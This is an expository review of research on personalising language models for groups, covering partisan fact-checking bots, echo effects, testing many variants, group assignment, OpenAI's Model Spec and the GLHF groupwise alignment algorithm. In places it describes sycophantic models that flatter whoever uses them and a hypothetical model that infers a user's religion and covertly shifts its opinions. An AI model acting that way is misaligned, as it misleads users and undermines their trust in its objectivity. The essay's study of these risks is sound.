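If training can fit a model to a group, an operator could offer different models to Democrats and Republicans, or to Catholics and atheists. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024) lists the likely benefits and harms of fitting models to individuals, and says that many of them also apply to models for small communities. It says people whose dialect or values the default model ignores would get better service, but society could split into groups with little in common. The paper is conceptual and reports no measurements.

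The word "fragment" covers several worries, and fixing one may not fix the others. People might lose shared facts as well as shared opinions. Models might confirm what their users already believe. Developers might be unable to test and correct so many variants. Fixed group labels might turn into stereotypes and leave out people who fit none of them.

### Shared facts

People already disagree about abortion, so models that reflect both sides don't create that disagreement. It would be worse if the two sides' models also disagreed about recent events. This could happen because training a model for opinions can also change its factual answers, and because a group's model might rely on the news sources the group trusts.

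He, Horne and Nevo (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, tested partisan sources with 705 Americans. They set up one GPT-5.1 bot to express left-leaning principles and search left-leaning news sites, and another to do the same for the right. Participants rated their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a bot, and then rated their trust again. In one study they used both bots, and in the other they chose one. The table shows the average change in trust.

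| Headline and verdict | Both bots | Chosen bot |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, bot says true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| False headline, bot says false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| True headline, bot says false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False headline, bot says true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

The left bot judged 88% to 91% of headlines correctly and the right bot 80% to 91%, so partisan framing didn't produce two separate sets of facts. It made little difference whether the bot shared the participant's politics. The main exception was true headlines that favoured the other side, where trust rose less after a verdict from a politically distant bot than after one from a more moderate bot. This result supports using a neutral model as much as it supports using a partisan one.

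The last two rows are more worrying, since people also followed the bots when the bots were wrong. Both bots were told to cite fact-checking sites such as Snopes where possible, which kept their errors fairly rare, but a model trained only on a group's opinions would have no such safeguard.

An operator can vary an answer's style while keeping its facts fixed. Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) did this in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks*, a study of 1,265 people around the 2024 American election. Participants rated how strongly they believed a political statement, saw other people's responses, and could then change their rating. In the treatment group, one of the three responses they saw came from a bot. The bot's instructions included whether the statement was true, and it adapted its news sources and rhetorical style to the reader.

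Beliefs moved toward the truth by 0.35 points on a five-point scale with the bot and by 0.10 without it. (One of the paper's tables swaps these two figures, but the text and the other results agree on the direction.) People with a bot also chose to follow other participants whose beliefs were more accurate. The experiment shows that a tailored message can still correct people, but it doesn't show that tailoring helped, because it had no bot that gave everyone the same message.

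Neither experiment used models trained on a group's opinions, so it is still unknown whether such models would make their users' factual beliefs diverge.

### Agreement with what users already believe

Kirk and colleagues expect personalised models to repeat a problem of recommender systems, which collect ratings only for the items they show. Users rate the answers they get, and further training favours similar answers, so the range of answers narrows. Sycophancy would make this worse. People also tend to choose like-minded models when they can. In a study by He and colleagues that let participants pick a bot, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning one and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

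How often a group's model would agree with its users depends on what developers train it to do. If 70% of a group holds one view and 30% the opposite, a model that always gives the most common answer agrees with a randomly chosen member 70% of the time, while a model that reproduces the group's spread of answers agrees 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A shared model that flatters whoever is using it could agree almost always, so keeping everyone on one model doesn't prevent users from having their views confirmed.

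Some evidence of this comes from ordinary models. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that political comments written with a model's help shifted toward the stance of whatever they replied to. This pushes people toward the extremes when they answer their own side and toward the centre when they answer the other side, and the first effect was stronger. Ideological polarisation on the platform rose, mostly among less active users, but hostility didn't. Because the study analysed real comments, it can't rule out other causes as firmly as an experiment could.

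A model with a group identity can also disagree with its user. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) had Americans talk with chatbots that were presented as members of their own party or the other one, and that either agreed or disagreed with them on an issue. Polarisation fell when the chatbot defied expectations, for instance when one from the participant's own party disagreed. Participants' opinions on the issue hardly changed. Polarisation fell mainly because they felt less warm toward their own party, which not everyone would consider an improvement.

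Group models can also give people practice in talking to the other side. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) reports less animosity after conversations with a chatbot prompted to represent the opposing party. The paper also warns that such a chatbot could present a caricature and reinforce the misperceptions that contact should correct. Group-conditioned training might help, since a model that reproduces the real spread of a party's opinions would represent the party more fairly than a stereotype would. These experiments involved short conversations, though, and months of talking to a like-minded model could have quite different effects.

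### Testing and correcting many variants

If testing leaves each of 50 variants with a 2% chance of a serious unnoticed fault, and the faults are independent, the chance that at least one variant has such a fault is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Each variant also has fewer users to notice a fault, and a correction to the shared model may not work the same way with every adapter.

Results for one variant may not hold for another. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) turned 5,376 online debates into nearly 150,000 conversations with language models, varying the user's politics, expertise and rhetorical strategy. The models responded differently to users with different politics, even when those users defended the same position. Fine-tuning on different political texts could largely erase this difference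 or reverse it. A developer would therefore have to test each variant with each kind of user, or 250 sets of tests for 50 variants and five kinds of user.

But a single model concentrates the risk. If the 50 groups are equally large, the average share of users exposed to a serious fault is 2% whether there is one model or 50. A fault in a single model reaches everyone, whereas with 50 models it usually reaches a small part of the public, and the operator can switch off the faulty adapter while the others keep running.

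Variants are also common already. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *Personalisation within bounds*, a longer first version of the 2024 paper, counted more than 140,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Every company that writes its own hidden instructions creates another variant, without changing any weights. Separate group models would add to a testing problem that developers already have. How much they would add is unclear, because Elbouanani and colleagues measured how variants differ, but not how much work it takes to find and repair their faults.

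### Who chooses the groups, and who assigns people to them?

A label such as "Muslim" or "over 65" covers people who disagree with one another, and a model trained on the most common answer treats them as if they all agreed. In their survey, Wu and Bodhwani argue that demographic attributes are most defensible for defining a population and checking results against it, and least defensible as evidence that a group has one proper viewpoint. A label's meaning can also change between surveys and social settings. Some people fit no label on the list, and others fit several whose most common answers differ.

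Earlier measurements support the worry. Naming a group often exaggerated how it differs from everyone else, and Suh and colleagues' training helped least for people whose race the survey recorded as "other". But a shared model also treats groups differently, and removing group labels wouldn't prevent that. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), which reviews work on language and AI, cites a finding that models show covert prejudice against speakers of African American English, more negative than any stereotype that researchers have measured in people.

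In most of the research, survey organisations effectively choose the groups, because a model can learn only the categories that a questionnaire records. An online community can define itself as a group, though it can't speak for everybody who shares its name. A company will tend to choose large or profitable groups. Each of these ways of choosing leaves some people out, so a system needs a good default for people who decline every label.

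Assigning a person to a group is a separate decision. Kirk and colleagues distinguish explicit signals, such as a stated preference, from implicit ones, such as the way someone writes. They expect implicit signals to carry more risk of profiling and privacy invasion, and explicit ratings to reinforce selection bias more. The 2023 version of their paper criticises a system that infers people's values from single remarks. The system took "I miss my mum" as a sign that the speaker values benevolence, and a parent's remark about making a daughter sleep in her own bed as a sign that the parent values power and conformity.

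If an operator silently classes a user as a conservative, the user can't see, correct or drop the label, as they could if they had picked it themselves, and may take the model's answers for neutral ones. The case for group models is therefore strongest when users choose them, or when a community openly provides one for its own members. But a model that someone freely chooses can still misrepresent the group.

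### The case against one model for everyone

A single model also reflects a particular set of views. Kirk and colleagues describe a "tyranny of the crowdworker", in which a few paid raters, often fewer than 100, shape the behaviour of a model with hundreds of millions of users. In one project they cite, five contractors supplied half of the data, and in another about 20 workers supplied 80%. They call the result *implicit personalisation*, because the model fits some people's preferences but not those of most users. When asked what a wedding looks like, one such system described mainly Western customs.

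Collecting choices from more people doesn't produce a model without a view. The usual reward training still favours broadly acceptable answers, which Halpern and colleagues note can be bland. Many developers also keep only the majority's choice between each pair of responses before training. This removes the size of each minority from the data, and in theory the reward model then ranks responses by how many majority votes they win.

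A default that very many people use might also narrow what they say and think. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites experiments in which writers took ideas from a language model. Readers found their stories more creative individually but more alike as a set. Using several companies' models may not help much. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models often give very similar answers, and suggests that this uniformity may spread to their users.

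It is less clear that ideas converge along with wording. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) compared the code that people submitted to contests on Kaggle, a data-science website. Submissions grew more alike in their syntax, but not in their approach to the problem. Code is a fairly special case, since contestants are rewarded for results and have a reason to look for a better approach. People get no such reward for holding an unusual opinion on a topic like pensions. Still, most of the evidence for homogenisation concerns stories, style and brainstorming, and it doesn't show that a shared model has narrowed political opinion.

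Separate models wouldn't necessarily preserve variety either. The 2023 version of Kirk and colleagues' paper describes three kinds of homogenisation: people can become more like their own past selves, more like similar users, or more like the technology's defaults. A group model would probably pull people less toward a common default and more toward their group's average. Each group might then become more uniform while the country stayed varied. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) uses a mathematical model of writers who repeatedly use a language model, and similarly finds that design choices determine whether the writers converge on one norm or each settle on their own.

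### Several views in one answer

With Overton-style answers, all users see the same facts, along with views they don't hold, and nobody has to assign users to groups. The answers can still be adapted to each reader. Kirk and colleagues point out that a user may want both examples from their own culture and a balanced account of other views.

This approach may leave out a small group's position even when the list looks complete to most people. The four Overton studies that Wu and Bodhwani coded all measured coverage for a population as a whole, not separately for subgroups or countries. The approach also doesn't suit tasks such as drafting a campaign speech, where the user needs one side's arguments.

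### Common rules with variation inside them

Kirk and colleagues propose three levels of rules, in which no lower level can override a higher one:

- Law sets the outer limit and forbids, for example, incitement to genocide and child abuse material.
- Each organisation then adds its own limits. One developer might allow models with far-left or far-right values, while another permits only centrist ones.
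- Users decide whatever remains, such as an answer's style and reading level.

This allows variation within limits, but it leaves most political questions to companies. It also does little to protect shared facts, because most false statements are legal. A developer who wants group models to agree on facts has to write that requirement into the second level and test for it.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, works in a similar way. The October 2025 version separated fixed rules from defaults that developers or users can override (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI introduced the current version on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) considers it similar in philosophy and practice in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*.

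Objectivity remains the default in OpenAI's Model Spec. According to 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, a Taiwanese news report, users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't adopt one by guessing what a user prefers. The report adds that OpenAI's models don't yet fully follow the new version. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new section on how conversations and stored memories should inform a model's understanding of people's preferences. It could be hard to distinguish between using someone's history and guessing their politics from it.

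On these terms, a developer could openly build an assistant that argues from a Catholic perspective, but a model that inferred a user's religion and quietly changed its opinions to match would break the objectivity default. In *our approach to the model spec*, from March 2026, OpenAI also promises never to use system messages, the hidden instructions that precede a conversation, to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products such as ChatGPT. The promise doesn't mention separately trained weights, although the objectivity default applies to them as well as to instructions.

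In July 2025, a United States executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. It said developers should not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user's prompt calls for them or the user can readily find out about them. A group adapter would seem to conflict with that standard if it were hidden, but might not if it were openly labelled. The order did not cover what companies offer the public.

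### One policy with a guarantee for every group

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, offer a way to serve many groups with a single policy, a rule that gives each candidate response a probability. The policy takes the user's group memberships as input. The developer lists the groups in advance, and they may overlap. A developer could solve each group's problem separately if the groups didn't overlap, but a 70-year-old Catholic woman belongs to at least three groups and can receive only one mix of responses. Ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations of memberships, many with hardly any data.

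For each group, the GLHF algorithm keeps a mix of responses and a weight. When a user arrives during training, it blends the mixes of that user's groups. The user then chooses between two responses, and the algorithm uses the choice to update all of those groups. The final policy is the average of the policies from every round.

The main theorem compares this policy with any fixed mix of responses that stays within a set distance of a reference mix. If the members of any group on the list voted between responses from the two, the mix would win by at most a small margin. With high probability, this is true of every group at once. The margin shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of people sampled from the group, so small groups get a weaker guarantee. Adding more groups weakens the guarantee only slightly, because the margin depends on their number only through its logarithm.

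A further result turns votes into *welfare*, the average value that members get from their responses. A group's *distortion* is the welfare of its best fixed mix divided by the welfare the policy gives it, so 1 means that the policy does equally well. If people choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula and value each response between 0 and 1, the upper limit on every group's distortion approaches

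(β/2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

as the data grow. Here β, a different constant from the one in DPO, measures how reliably people pick the response they value more. When β is 1, a person picks a response worth 1 over a response worth 0 about 73% of the time. The limit is then 1.08, so every group gets at least 92% of the welfare of its best mix. When β is 4, the person picks the better response 98% of the time, but the limit is 2.07 and the guarantee falls to 48%.

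More reliable choices weaken the guarantee because people who always pick the response they like better, even if only slightly, don't reveal how much they care. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee more in the worst case, where group membership is unrelated to preferences. If nearly all members of a group share a favourite response that the policy may give, the distortion can approach 1.

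The tests of GLHF used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, and ratings of six explanations of why the sky is blue, given by Claude Haiku 4.5 playing different personas. Each person's choice was simulated from the ratings. The table shows the distortion for the worst-served group.

| Method | Coffees | Explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
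| Nash learning from human feedback | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Using group memberships clearly helped the worst-served group, though in the coffee test, serving every option equally often did almost as well. Neither test trained a language model to write anything. The researchers also chose the coffee groups by judgement after looking at part of the data.

GLHF removes the need for a separate model for each group or combination of groups, but people in different groups still get different mixes of answers. It also needs to know each user's groups, so someone still has to draw up the list of groups and assign people to them. Most importantly, its guarantee covers people's preferences, not factual accuracy. Two of the six explanations of why the sky is blue were wrong, and the simulated raters rarely liked them best. If one group had preferred a wrong explanation,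 the same algorithm would have pushed answers for that group's members toward it.
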